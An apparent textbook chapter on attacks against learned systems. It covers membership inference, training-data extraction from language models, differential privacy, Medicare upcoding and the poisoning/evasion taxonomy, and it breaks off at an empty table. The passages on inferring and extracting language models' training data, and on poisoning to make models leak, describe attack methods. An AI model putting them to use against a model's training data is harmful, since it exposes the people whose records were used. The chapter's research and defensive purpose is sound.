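Membership inference began with genetics. Studies of a disease used to publish how common each of many thousands of DNA variants was among their patients. These were averages over a whole group, so they seemed safe to release. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use such averages to tell whether that person was in the group. For each variant j, their test computes

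Dⱼ = |yⱼ − pⱼ| − |yⱼ − mⱼ|

where yⱼ is the share of the person's two gene copies that have the variant (0, ½ or 1), pⱼ is its frequency in the general population and mⱼ is its frequency in the study. A positive Dⱼ means that the person is closer to the study group than to the population.

A single variant reveals almost nothing about whether a person took part in a study. In a study of 100 patients, if every variant has a frequency of 30%, taking part raises a person's Dⱼ by about 0.003 on average, while chance moves it by about 0.03. Averaging over 10,000 independent variants reduces the effect of chance a hundredfold, to 0.0003, so the shift from taking part is then about nine times as large as the effect of chance. Weak evidence adds up in much the same way in a naive Bayes filter. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such data from public access.

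If the study group and the reference population differ in ancestry, the test may wrongly identify someone who shares the patients' ancestry as a member of the study group. Tests on language models later had the same problem.

Reza Shokri and colleagues extended membership inference to classifiers in 2017. A classifier is often more confident about records it has trained on, especially if it overfits. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how they used shadow models, which imitate the model under attack. An insurer could apply the method to the hospital's tool as follows:

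1. Collect or invent records similar to the hospital's.
2. Train several shadow models, each on a different part of these records.
3. Note each shadow model's outputs for records it trained on and for records it didn't.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of outputs apart.
5. Enter the applicant's details into the real tool and run the classifier on the result.

Shokri and colleagues' attack infers whether a person's record was in a model's training data. On a collection of Texas hospital records, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacker needs most of the person's record to run the attack, so they learn only whether the model was trained on it.

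When a patient is easy to classify, a tool's high confidence is poor evidence that it trained on their record. For a typical patient, its confidence might be 97% whether or not it trained on the record. For an unusual patient, it might be 95% if it did and 60% if it didn't. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, therefore judges each record separately. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and calculates which group would be more likely to produce the real model's output.

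### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose 100 of an insurer's 10,000 applicants are in the hospital's data, and the insurer can choose between two attacks.

| | Cautious attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members it names | 5% | 60% |
| Share of non-members it names | 0.05% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on equal numbers of each | 52.5% | 60% |
| Members named | 5 | 60 |
| Non-members named | about 5 | 3,960 |

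An attack that does no better than guessing for almost everyone can still be dangerous for a few people. The broad attack has the higher average accuracy, but only 1.5% of the people it lists are in the data, so the list is of little use to the insurer. The cautious attack lists ten people, and the five patients who are in the data have lost their privacy.

Average accuracy can hide a few very exposed people, so researchers report the share of members (people in the training data) that an attack finds when it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of non-members. Random guessing would find 1% of members at that setting. Researchers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Like average accuracy, the AUC can hide the few people who are very exposed.

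### Do the attacks work on large language models?

Large language models are usually trained on each document only once or a few times among billions of others, so any single document leaves a faint trace. Attackers also can't easily train reference models of that size. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) worked at a smaller scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and running LiRA on them.

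The attack, LiRA, beat chance, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under typical training conditions. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as members of one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Many results for individual texts could also flip if the researchers trained the model on the same data in a different order.

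These results shouldn't reassure the hospital, whose model would probably be small and might be trained on the same few records many times. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 with attacks that needed much less computation. Their tests often compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023, so an attack can do well by recognising newer topics. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Das and others, who trained a classifier that only counted words and never used the language model. It found 94.7% of the members while wrongly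 flagging 5% of the non-members, far better than the best published attack on the benchmark.

Even and colleagues compare different tests to medical studies. Retraining a model many times, with a coin flip deciding whether a record goes in, is like a randomised trial. Comparing old documents with new ones is like an observational study in which the treated patients were younger to begin with. They propose statistical corrections for these differences, but these work only if the researcher has measured the features on which the two groups differ.

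Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published both the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They took a copy saved partway through and compared texts it had already trained on with texts that came later in the shuffled order. Their word-counting classifiers then did no better than chance, as they should. The six published attacks they tried on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also did no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. They didn't test LiRA because of the cost of training reference models.

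*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters and public training data. The researchers matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best attacks did better than in earlier work, with an average AUC of 0.68. Much of this success came from curated mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

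Even the 0.68 may be partly an artefact. Shi and colleagues discarded a possible non-member text if at least a fifth of its 13-token sequences also appeared in the training data. This removes texts full of stock phrases from the non-members but not from the members, and Wang and colleagues object to a similar filter in an older benchmark. Shi and colleagues checked that a word-counting classifier couldn't tell the groups apart, but that classifier ignores word order and could miss a difference in stock phrases.

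It is much easier to tell whether a model trained on a whole collection than on one document. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a test can combine weak signals from every item in the collection, as Homer's test did with DNA variants. This can help a publisher show that a company trained a model on its archive. It could also expose a patient with hundreds of notes in the training data, even if no single note is detectable.

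### Text that a model can repeat

To test for extraction, researchers usually give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it produces the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). A match is not always a leak, since a medical chatbot that completes "the patient denies chest" with "pain" doesn't reveal anyone's notes when doctors write this phrase all the time.

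Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measure how much of this is ordinary predictability by running the same test on similar text that the model can't have seen. They compute

p = (1 + the number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (1 + the number of unseen passages)

where a passage's score is the probability that the model will produce it. If a note scores higher than all 999 comparison notes, p is 0.001, and predictability is a poor explanation. On Wikipedia, the largest OLMo 2 model reproduced 10-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore false alarms. The method needs comparison passages that really are similar, so it has the same weak point as tests of membership.

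Some extracted passages are too long to have been produced by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering nearly the whole text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2025. The study covered only 14 books and four models, and it doesn't claim that this model memorizes more than the others. Famous novels are widely copied and quoted on the web, while a doctor's note may occur only once, so the result is little evidence of the risk to a patient.

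An attacker may also be able to tell that a text was in the training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training texts that LiRA had correctly identified. Even for the easiest one to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### A limit on what any attacker can learn

All these experiments measure what particular attacks achieved, and a better attack may come along after the hospital has released its tool. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others introduced in 2006, is a guarantee that holds against every attack. A mechanism M, meaning any procedure that turns a database into a published answer, is ε-differentially private if

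log [P(M(D₁) = t) / P(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

for every possible answer t and every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record. Changing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any answer by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

The procedure must include some randomness to meet the definition. Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One record changes the true count by at most 1, say from 120 to 121. The hospital can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, in which a value becomes less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from the centre. Any published number is then almost as likely if the true count is 120 as if it is 121.

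Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the database contains Ruth Adler's record or another patient's in its place. Seeing the answer can multiply their odds that the record is hers by at most e^ε. If they start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, their probability can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest probability from a start of 50% | Highest probability from a start of 1% |
|---|---|---|
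| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |

With an ε of 5, the guarantee still holds but provides very little protection. Repeated releases also weaken it, because the values of ε add up. Ten tools trained on the same records, each with an ε of 0.1, could together raise an attacker's confidence that a person's record was used from 50% to 73%.

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy doesn't require the hospital to guess what an attacker knows. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who has every record except one and unlimited computing power. For each possible version of the missing record, the attacker simulates the mechanism and compares the results with the real answers. If ε is small, the simulations are too similar for a limited number of answers to show which version is right. The guarantee holds even if the attacker wrote all the other records,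 so it also protects against poisoning attacks meant to make a model leak someone else's data.

### A private classifier and its price

Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, showed how to publish a differentially private support vector machine (SVM). In its simplest form, an SVM is a linear classifier whose weights w minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) × the sum of the losses on the n training records

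The loss is zero for a record that is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, and it grows steadily below that. C sets how much these losses count. The term ½‖w‖² penalises large weights, which also limits how far one patient can move them. If the classifier uses F features and no patient's feature vector is longer than κ, changing one record changes the weights by at most 4Cκ√F/n in total. Rubinstein and colleagues train the SVM as usual and then add Laplace noise to every weight, with scale

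4Cκ√F / (εn)

Suppose the hospital's tool sorts people into high and low risk using 25 features, with C and κ both equal to 1. With 10,000 patients and an ε of 0.1, the noise has a scale of 0.02. With 1,000 patients, the scale would be 0.2, because each patient has ten times as much influence.

The sign of a patient's score decides between high and low risk, so the noise matters if it changes that sign. By Rubinstein and colleagues' formula, there is at least a 95% chance that the noise changes no possible patient's score by more than about 0.8. The original scores in this example are at most about 1.4 from zero, so a change of 0.8 could reverse many decisions. If the hospital accepts an ε of 1 instead, the limit falls to about 0.08. These limits are for the worst case, and the usual error would be smaller.

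SVMs with curved boundaries leak data more obviously, because they are usually stored with copies of some of the training records. A hospital that published one would also publish those patients' data. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid this by replacing the patients' features with randomly chosen waves that can approximate the curve. They then train a linear SVM on these features and add noise to its weights.

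They also proved that no method can give both very strong privacy and a very close match to the ordinary SVM. Suppose a mechanism's scores must all be within a of the linear SVM's, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If a is less than √C/(2n), then

ε ≥ log [(1 − δ)/δ]

The proof uses two databases that differ in one record but whose SVMs give some input scores more than 2a apart, so no classifier can score that input within a of both. If the published classifier has a 95% chance of being within a of the SVM for the database actually used, it has at most a 5% chance of being within a of the other SVM. An attacker who sees which SVM it is close to can multiply their odds on the right database by at least 19, enough to raise their confidence from 50% to 95%. Allowing this increase requires an ε of at least 2.9.

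The theorem rules out strong privacy only when the tool's scores must be very close to the ordinary SVM's. In the hospital's case, √C/(2n) is 0.00005, and no patient needs a score that precise. The theorem also concerns closeness to the ordinary SVM rather than how well the tool predicts heart disease, and a noisier classifier might predict almost as well. The two results leave a wide gap between an error of 0.00005, where strong privacy is impossible, and the 0.08 that the noise method guarantees with an ε of 1.

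### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what the hospital's tool can reveal because of any one record, but it doesn't stop the tool from revealing facts about people in general. If the tool shows that smokers in one postcode have twice the usual risk of heart disease, an insurer allowed to use this finding can charge all of them more. Ruth Adler would pay the higher price even if she had refused to let the hospital use her record, because the other 9,999 records would have shown the same pattern. The finding may be true and useful to doctors, and adding enough noise to hide it would defeat the purpose of the tool.

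The definition also protects individual records, and one person may have several. If Ruth has 20 visits in the data and each counts as a separate record, an ε of 0.1 limits the combined effect of her visits only to a factor of e², or about 7.4. An attacker's confidence could then rise from 50% to 88%. The hospital can prevent this by treating all of a patient's visits as one record, but it must then add more noise to get the same ε. Grouping records by person is harder with ordinary text, where one person's details may be scattered across messages that other people wrote.

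## Insurers, doctors and claimants who play to a payment model

An insurer that sets its own prices wants to know which applicants are sick, but if a government pays it more for sicker members, it gains when their records make them look sick.

Medicare is the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, which covers 55% of eligible people, it pays private insurers a monthly amount per member, and the insurers pay for the care. If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would look for healthy members. Medicare therefore uses risk adjustment, which means paying an insurer more for members whom a fitted formula predicts will cost more.

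### How a diagnosis becomes money

The formula gives each member a risk score:

risk score = a weight for age, sex and similar facts + the sum of the weights of the recorded conditions

monthly payment = base payment × risk score

The weights come from a regression, which calculates the values that best predict costs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, fits the regression to data on people in traditional Medicare, using one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's spending. A score of 1 means average spending.

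If the base payment is $1,000 a month, an insurer that records one more condition with a weight of 0.3 gets another $300 a month, or $3,600 a year. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly report of MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts the actual average for the 20 most common conditions at about $3,400 a year. In one of its examples, Medicare would have paid $8,010 in 2022 for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if his insurer had also reported vascular disease.

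### True records and wrong payments

Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly for procedures, so they have little reason to record every condition. The payment formula is fitted to their records but used to pay insurers, who have a strong incentive to record as many conditions as they can.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in traditional Medicare have vascular disease, but doctors record it for only 100 of them. Everyone with the disease costs $15,240 a year, and everyone else costs $11,190, so the average is $12,000. The 900 people without a recorded diagnosis cost $11,640 on average, because 100 of them have the disease. The regression therefore predicts $11,640 for a person without the diagnosis and $3,600 more for a person with it.

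A private insurer enrolls 1,000 people like these and records the disease in all 200 who have it. Medicare pays 800 × $11,640 + 200 × $15,240 = $12.36 million for people whose care costs $12 million. It pays 3% too much even though every diagnosis is correct. The insurer has broken the stationarity assumption by recording the disease more completely than the data used to fit the formula did.

An insurer can also report conditions that the patient's medical record doesn't support, which Medicare forbids. Federal auditors found no support for 70% of the diagnoses they checked, but they had chosen types that were especially likely to be wrong, so the figure doesn't apply to diagnoses in general. For acute strokes that appeared on one doctor's record but on no hospital record, the error rate was 96%. Most of these patients had probably had a stroke in the past, which doesn't raise the score.

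The third way for an insurer to gain is to enroll people who cost less than the formula predicts, which MedPAC calls favorable selection. This requires no change to anyone's record, because people with the same score can have very different costs. It can happen without the insurer planning it, for example because people who seldom see a doctor don't mind an insurer that limits their choice of doctors.

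### Measuring the extra diagnoses

If private insurers' members have higher scores than people in traditional Medicare, they may simply be sicker. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) avoids this problem by looking at whole counties. When people in a county move from traditional Medicare to private insurers, the county doesn't become sicker, so its average score should stay the same. Suppose private insurers' recording raises scores by 6%, and their share of a county goes from 20% to 40%. The county's average score then rises by 0.2 × 6%, or 1.2%, although nobody's health has changed.

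Geruso and Layton found that people's scores are 6% to 16% higher with a private insurer than they would be in traditional Medicare. UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), which reported an early version of the work, adds that the highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors. The method could mislead if the counties where private insurance grew fastest were also becoming sicker for other reasons.

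A 2025 study that MedPAC cites suggests that doctors' employers also affect risk scores. After primary care doctors joined a corporate practice, their patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. A change in the patients' health does not easily explain this, because they used no more care and scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise.

### Selecting against the formula

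Until 2004, Medicare's payments to private insurers depended mainly on facts such as age and sex, so insurers had reason to avoid people with chronic illnesses. Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, used individual records from 1994 to 2006 to see what happened when payments began to depend on diagnoses. Private insurers enrolled people with higher risk scores than before, as Medicare intended. But these people cost less than the formula predicted from their scores, and this gap grew after the change.

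This can happen because costs vary more among sick people. Suppose the formula predicts $6,000 a member for one group, half of whom will cost $4,000 and half $8,000. It predicts $30,000 a member for a sicker group, half of whom will cost $15,000 and half $45,000. An insurer that attracts only the cheaper half of each group earns $2,000 a member from the first and $15,000 from the second. Without risk adjustment, it would have avoided the second group.

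The size of the effect is less certain. In one 2011 draft, Brown and colleagues estimated that Medicare paid private insurers $30 billion more in 2006 than the same people would have cost it in traditional Medicare. In a draft a month later, they lowered the estimate to $23 billion. Both drafts concluded that overpayments rose after risk adjustment. In the final version, they say only that they found no evidence of a net fall, which is still a poor result for a formula meant to reduce overpayments.

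### The dispute over $76 billion

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay private insurers $615 billion in 2026, 14% more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Favorable selection | 57 |
| More intensive recording of diagnoses | 22 |
| Everything else | −3 |
| Total | 76 |

The $22 billion remains after a correction. MedPAC projects that private insurers' recording will raise their members' scores by 10%. CMS cuts all these scores by 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high. Because the cut is the same for every insurer, it penalizes those that record less. In 2024 it exceeded the score inflation at insurers covering 16% of members, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level.

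Geruso recommended giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. CMS did something similar in a new version of the formula, phased in between 2024 and 2026. It dropped angina, which the private plans with the most intensive recording had reported about 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also gave diabetes the same weight with or without complications. MedPAC credits the new formula with most of the recent fall in overpayment, from 21% in 2023 to 14%. But paying the same for mild and severe diabetes gives insurers another reason to prefer members whose diabetes is mild.

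CMS could also fit the formula to private insurers' own records. In the vascular disease example, the formula would then predict $11,190 for a person without the diagnosis and $15,240 for a person with it. An insurer that recorded all 200 cases would get exactly what its members cost. One that recorded only half would lose $405 a member, so insurers would still have to search for diagnoses to avoid losing money.

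Private insurers dispute MedPAC's numbers. On the day the report came out, Buck (2026) responded in *MedPAC*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance. She cited a study by CMS leaders that estimated the effect of intensive recording at 1.5% to 2%, compared with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10%. She also cited an industry group's report that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayment for 2024, although the program itself had not changed.

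The second objection is fair, because the total depends a lot on method. MedPAC itself has cut its estimate for 2025 from 20% to 17%. The first objection matters less than it seems, because MedPAC now puts the remaining effect of recording at 4%. Even if that effect were zero, selection would leave an overpayment of $54 billion.

MedPAC's estimate of the recording effect assumes that people in both programs are equally sick on average if they match on age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the program for people on low incomes) and whether they live in a nursing home. A 2025 study that used laboratory results and medical records instead of insurers' codes provides some independent support for this. It found that obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private insurers' members, though diabetes was more common.

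MedPAC also compared its estimate with insurers' bids, which state what they expect to spend. The bids imply that insurers provide medical care for 28% less than traditional Medicare before adjusting for selection and recording, and 18% less after. Recent studies put the saving between 12% and 16%, so the adjustment is more likely to be too small than too large, although those studies also have limitations.

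Insurers must spend part of the extra money on benefits that attract members, such as dental care or lower premiums. In an example from MedPAC, three insurers cover identical people at identical cost. The first has an average score of 0.97 and can offer $15 a month in extra benefits. The second records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03 and lets it offer $52. The third scores 0.97 and has the top quality rating, but can offer only $49. An insurer that would rather not search for diagnoses may therefore lose members to one that does, much as a publisher that won't buy links can lose its place in search results.

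### Audits and settlements

CMS can check diagnoses against patients' medical records and demand its money back, but it has recovered little. Audits of 37 contracts for 2007 brought in only $13.7 million, because CMS collected just for the patients it had sampled. Suppose an audit of 200 randomly chosen members finds $100,000 in overpayments at an insurer with 20,000 members. The insurer owes $100,000 if CMS can collect only for the sample, but $10 million if CMS can apply the error rate to all members.

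In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that let it do this for payments from 2018 onward. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down because CMS had not followed the proper procedure. CMS has appealed. In May 2025, before the ruling, CMS had announced that it would audit all contracts, with more staff and better technology. It selected 355 contracts for its audit of 2019 payments, up from 58 for 2018.

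The largest recent settlement came in January 2026, when affiliates of the health care company Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million. The US government had accused them of pressing doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits. The settlement did not determine whether the accusation was true.

Audits and lawsuits of this kind deal with unsupported diagnoses, so they can't recover the $57 billion that MedPAC attributes to selection, or whatever part of the $22 billion comes from recording real conditions more fully.

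### Doctors and the insurer's own model

Insurers are also targets when they use formulas to decide which bills to pay. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) argued that health care might be one of the first places where attacks on learned systems become common. Doctors and hospitals earn more when an insurer's software approves a claim, and they write the records that the software uses.

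They knew of no technically advanced attacks in health care at the time, but thought cruder ones were extremely common in billing. Some doctors upcode, meaning they bill for a more expensive service than they provided, and some exaggerate how long a patient was under anesthesia. Other cases are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society, an organization of hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A doctor who follows this advice reports nothing false but leaves out a true diagnosis so that the patient gets covered.

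Finlayson and colleagues also imagined an insurer that uses a model to refuse opioid prescriptions. The model rates a patient as high-risk if the notes contain "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", but as low-risk if they contain "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence". A doctor who is sure that a patient needs the drug could choose the second wording. This would be a good-word attack, though the doctor may be acting in the patient's interest.

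Another of their examples shows how defences could lead to more sophisticated attacks. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if an image classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest clinic could send a photograph of another patient's mole. If the insurer starts checking that the photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could alter a genuine one. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues had already fooled three medical image classifiers that they built themselves, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). In one case, a classifier correctly called a mole benign with over 99% confidence, but called it malignant with 100% confidence after they altered the image imperceptibly.

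The researchers suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, so that an investigator can tell if anyone altered it later. The fingerprint would not help if the clinic turned the camera instead. The researchers note that rotating an image can also fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle. A fingerprint of a doctor's note would have the same limit, because the doctor chooses the words before the fingerprint is made.

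### Automated coding and automated review

Hospitals and insurers have both automated more of this work since 2019. Many hospitals now use programs that listen to a consultation, draft the doctor's note and suggest billing codes. MedPAC reports that some private Medicare insurers and their contractors appear to use AI to find the patient records most likely to contain another payable diagnosis.

In January 2026, CMS began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so they gain when requests are refused, but a clinician must confirm each refusal. California has also barred health insurers, since January 2025, from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. In February 2025, a federal judge let patients proceed with part of a lawsuit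 accusing UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut short their nursing care. The company denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions.

A hospital is better placed to learn what a model accepts than the spammers that Lowd and Meek studied. Each claim works as a test message, because the insurer has to pay or refuse it. A large hospital sends enough routine claims to learn which codes and phrases get paid, so it doesn't need to submit any just to test the system. If it trains its coding software on past approvals, the software could learn this even if no one intends to deceive the insurer. Hospitals have the motive and the data to do this, but none of the developments above shows that one has.

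### Why it is hard to call this an attack

Medicare needs insurers and hospitals to provide care and requires them to report diagnoses, so it can't block them the way a mail service can block a spammer without losing anything. The people who submit the data are licensed to do so, and most of what they submit is probably true.

A single recorded diagnosis is often not enough to identify an attack. Private insurers pay staff to search old medical records for diagnoses that doctors left off their claims. In 2022 these searches were the only source of 9 million recorded conditions, and MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only in this way brought insurers $24 billion in 2023. Some insurers treat the searches as a separate source of income, which makes them attacks under Dalvi and colleagues' test of whether the change is a function of the classifier. But any one of the 9 million may be a real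 illness that a doctor forgot to report. The overpayment becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of members with similar people in traditional Medicare. Finlayson and colleagues made the same point about billing codes in 2018, warning that a combination of truthful codes could bring in an unusually high payment.

The test used to tell the two kettle publishers apart, whether the page became more useful as its score rose, works better here. Insurers often send a nurse to a member's home to ask about their health, and doctors ask similar questions at yearly check-ups. If a nurse finds untreated heart disease and a doctor then treats it, the member is better off and the higher payment covers a real cost. But in 2022, a third of the conditions found in these assessments appeared nowhere else in that year's records of care.

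MedPAC wants Medicare to stop counting diagnoses from these assessments, whichever program they come from. This is like a search engine ignoring suspicious links instead of penalizing the page they point to. Medicare would still pay an insurer for a real illness its nurse found once a doctor had treated it, and nobody would have to prove the insurer's intent. The change would not address selection, where the insurer may have submitted no data that anyone could reject.

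## A taxonomy of attacks, tested on the cases

An insurer that reports too many diagnoses and a spammer who pads an advertisement both gain when a learned system makes a mistake, but a defence against one would not stop the other. A designer therefore needs a way to group attacks that call for similar defences.

The spam cases suggest classifying attacks by what they change, what harm they do and how specific their target is. Padding changes the message being filtered so that unwanted mail gets through, while a dictionary attack changes the mail the filter learns from so that wanted mail is blocked. A spammer is often happy to get any advertisement through, but the contractor who wanted to stop a rival's bid cares about a single letter.

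### Three axes and eight classes

Barreno and colleagues proposed an axis for each of these distinctions in 2006 and revised the definitions in 2010:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained system already makes.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful items through, and an availability attack denies people the use of the system, usually by blocking legitimate items.
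- Specificity: a targeted attack aims at one particular item, and an indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class of them.

"Poisoning" is a newer name for a causative attack, and "evasion" for an exploratory attack on integrity.

Two choices on each of three axes make eight classes. The examples below are mostly adaptations of those in the 2010 paper.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
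| Causative, targeted | Get the filter to learn a harmless message with the same words as one planned advertisement | Get the filter to learn that the words of a rival's bid mean spam |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Do this for many versions of an advertisement, any of which will do | Get the filter to learn that a whole dictionary means spam |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen advertisement | Flood one person's inbox with replies to spam sent in their name |
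| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try disguises on many advertisements and send whichever gets through | Flood inboxes across an organisation in the same way |

In the flooding attack, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam campaign. The victim then receives notices of failed delivery, out-of-office replies and angry complaints, and can't find their real mail among them.

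Barreno and colleagues describe every axis of the taxonomy as a spectrum, specificity in particular, so the classes have no sharp boundaries. For example, a contractor's attempt to block bids from three rivals falls between a targeted attack and an indiscriminate one.

A designer can use the grid to look for attacks that nobody has tried. Spammers' known attacks were mostly exploratory attacks on integrity, such as padding and misspelling. The Berkeley researchers instead studied causative attacks on availability, partly because only a system that learns can suffer a causative attack. This led them to the dictionary and focused attacks.

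In 2006 they had also filled the grid with possible defences, which they described as speculative. They suggested countering causative attacks with regularisation, which penalises complicated rules so that a few odd examples have less effect. They suggested countering exploratory attacks by hiding information about the filter. Adding some randomness to the boundary between the classes might help against targeted attacks, because an attacker who needs one particular message to land on the right side can't be sure where the boundary is.

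The definition of an "availability" attack changed between the two papers. In the 2006 paper, the attack had to cause so many errors of both kinds that the system became unusable, at least for one person or service. In the 2010 paper, it only had to block legitimate items. An attack that stops a single bid barely fits the 2006 definition, because the filter still works for everything else.

### An attack as a game

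The 2010 paper also describes attacks as games between an attacker and a defender. An exploratory attack goes like this:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure, A_E, for producing the mail that the filter will meet in use.
3. Training data X arrive from a distribution P_T that the attacker does not control, and the algorithm produces a filter, f = H(X).
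4. The attacker applies A_E, using whatever they know about X and f, and so sets the distribution P_E of later mail.
5. The defender adds up the cost of the filter's decisions on that mail.

In a causative attack the attacker has one more choice:

1. The defender chooses H.
2. The attacker chooses two procedures, A_T for the training data and A_E for later mail.
3. The attacker applies A_T, which shapes P_T. Training data X arrive from this distribution, and the algorithm produces f = H(X).
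4. The attacker applies A_E and sets P_E.
5. The defender adds up the cost.

Huang and colleagues merge the two into one game, in which an exploratory attacker simply doesn't use A_T.

An attacker who has both procedures can combine them. In 2006 James Newsome and others described such an attack, which they called a red herring attack, on Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise malicious code that changes its appearance. The attacker puts the same meaningless features into every malicious sample that Polygraph trains on, so Polygraph learns that malicious code always has them. The attacker then leaves them out of later code, which gets through.

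Here the defender moves first, so the attacker can adapt to the finished filter. Dalvi and colleagues gave the defender the last move instead. They adjusted their filter for spammers who make the best possible changes against an ordinary filter but don't respond to the adjustment. Barreno and colleagues point out that if spammers change nothing, the adjusted filter misclassifies some messages that the ordinary one would have classified correctly.

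Real attackers and defenders play many rounds, which allows slow poisoning, a method Huang and colleagues call the "boiling frog". An attacker who plans to overwhelm a network adds a little extra traffic in the first week and slightly more each week after. The network's detector retrains weekly on the traffic that the previous week's version accepted, so it gradually comes to accept volumes it would have rejected at the start.

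The other two axes determine the cost function, C(x, f(x), y), which gives the cost to the defender when the filter labels message x as f(x) and the true label is y. Suppose a filter receives 100 legitimate messages and 100 spam messages. It blocks 30 legitimate messages, including the rival's bid, and lets through 5 spam messages, but it blocks the one a particular spammer most wanted to deliver. If each success for the attacker adds 1 to the cost, the total cost of these 35 mistakes is different for each kind of attack.

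| Kind of attack | What costs the defender 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity, indiscriminate | Each spam message delivered | 5 |
| Integrity, targeted | Delivery of the chosen spam message | 0 |
| Availability, indiscriminate | Each legitimate message blocked | 30 |
| Availability, targeted | Loss of the bid | 1 |

A more realistic function would give the bid a far higher cost than an ordinary letter. A defender who measured only the filter's error rate would see 17.5% in all four cases.

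### Harm without a wrong decision

The original axes do not cover an insurer that learns who attended a heart clinic. In 2011 Huang and colleagues added a third kind of security violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses a system's responses to infer confidential information from its training data. With three violations instead of two, the taxonomy has 12 classes.

Membership inference against one applicant is a targeted, exploratory attack on privacy, while collecting whatever training text a chatbot will repeat is an indiscriminate one. In the causative versions, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model leaks more about other people.

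Privacy is easy to add to the axis but not to the game, because the game's cost function compares each decision with the correct one. A hospital's risk calculator could be right about every patient and still reveal whose records it was trained on. The harm from a disclosure depends on how much the attacker learns, which is closer to what differential privacy limits. Huang and colleagues treat privacy separately for a similar reason, calling it qualitatively different from the other violations.

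### The cases in one table

The same terms can loosely describe rankings and payments. A page that ranks higher than it deserves, or a payment that is too high, is like delivered spam. A legitimate page that loses its ranking is like a legitimate email that the filter blocks.

| Attack | Incentive | Data the attacker controls | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
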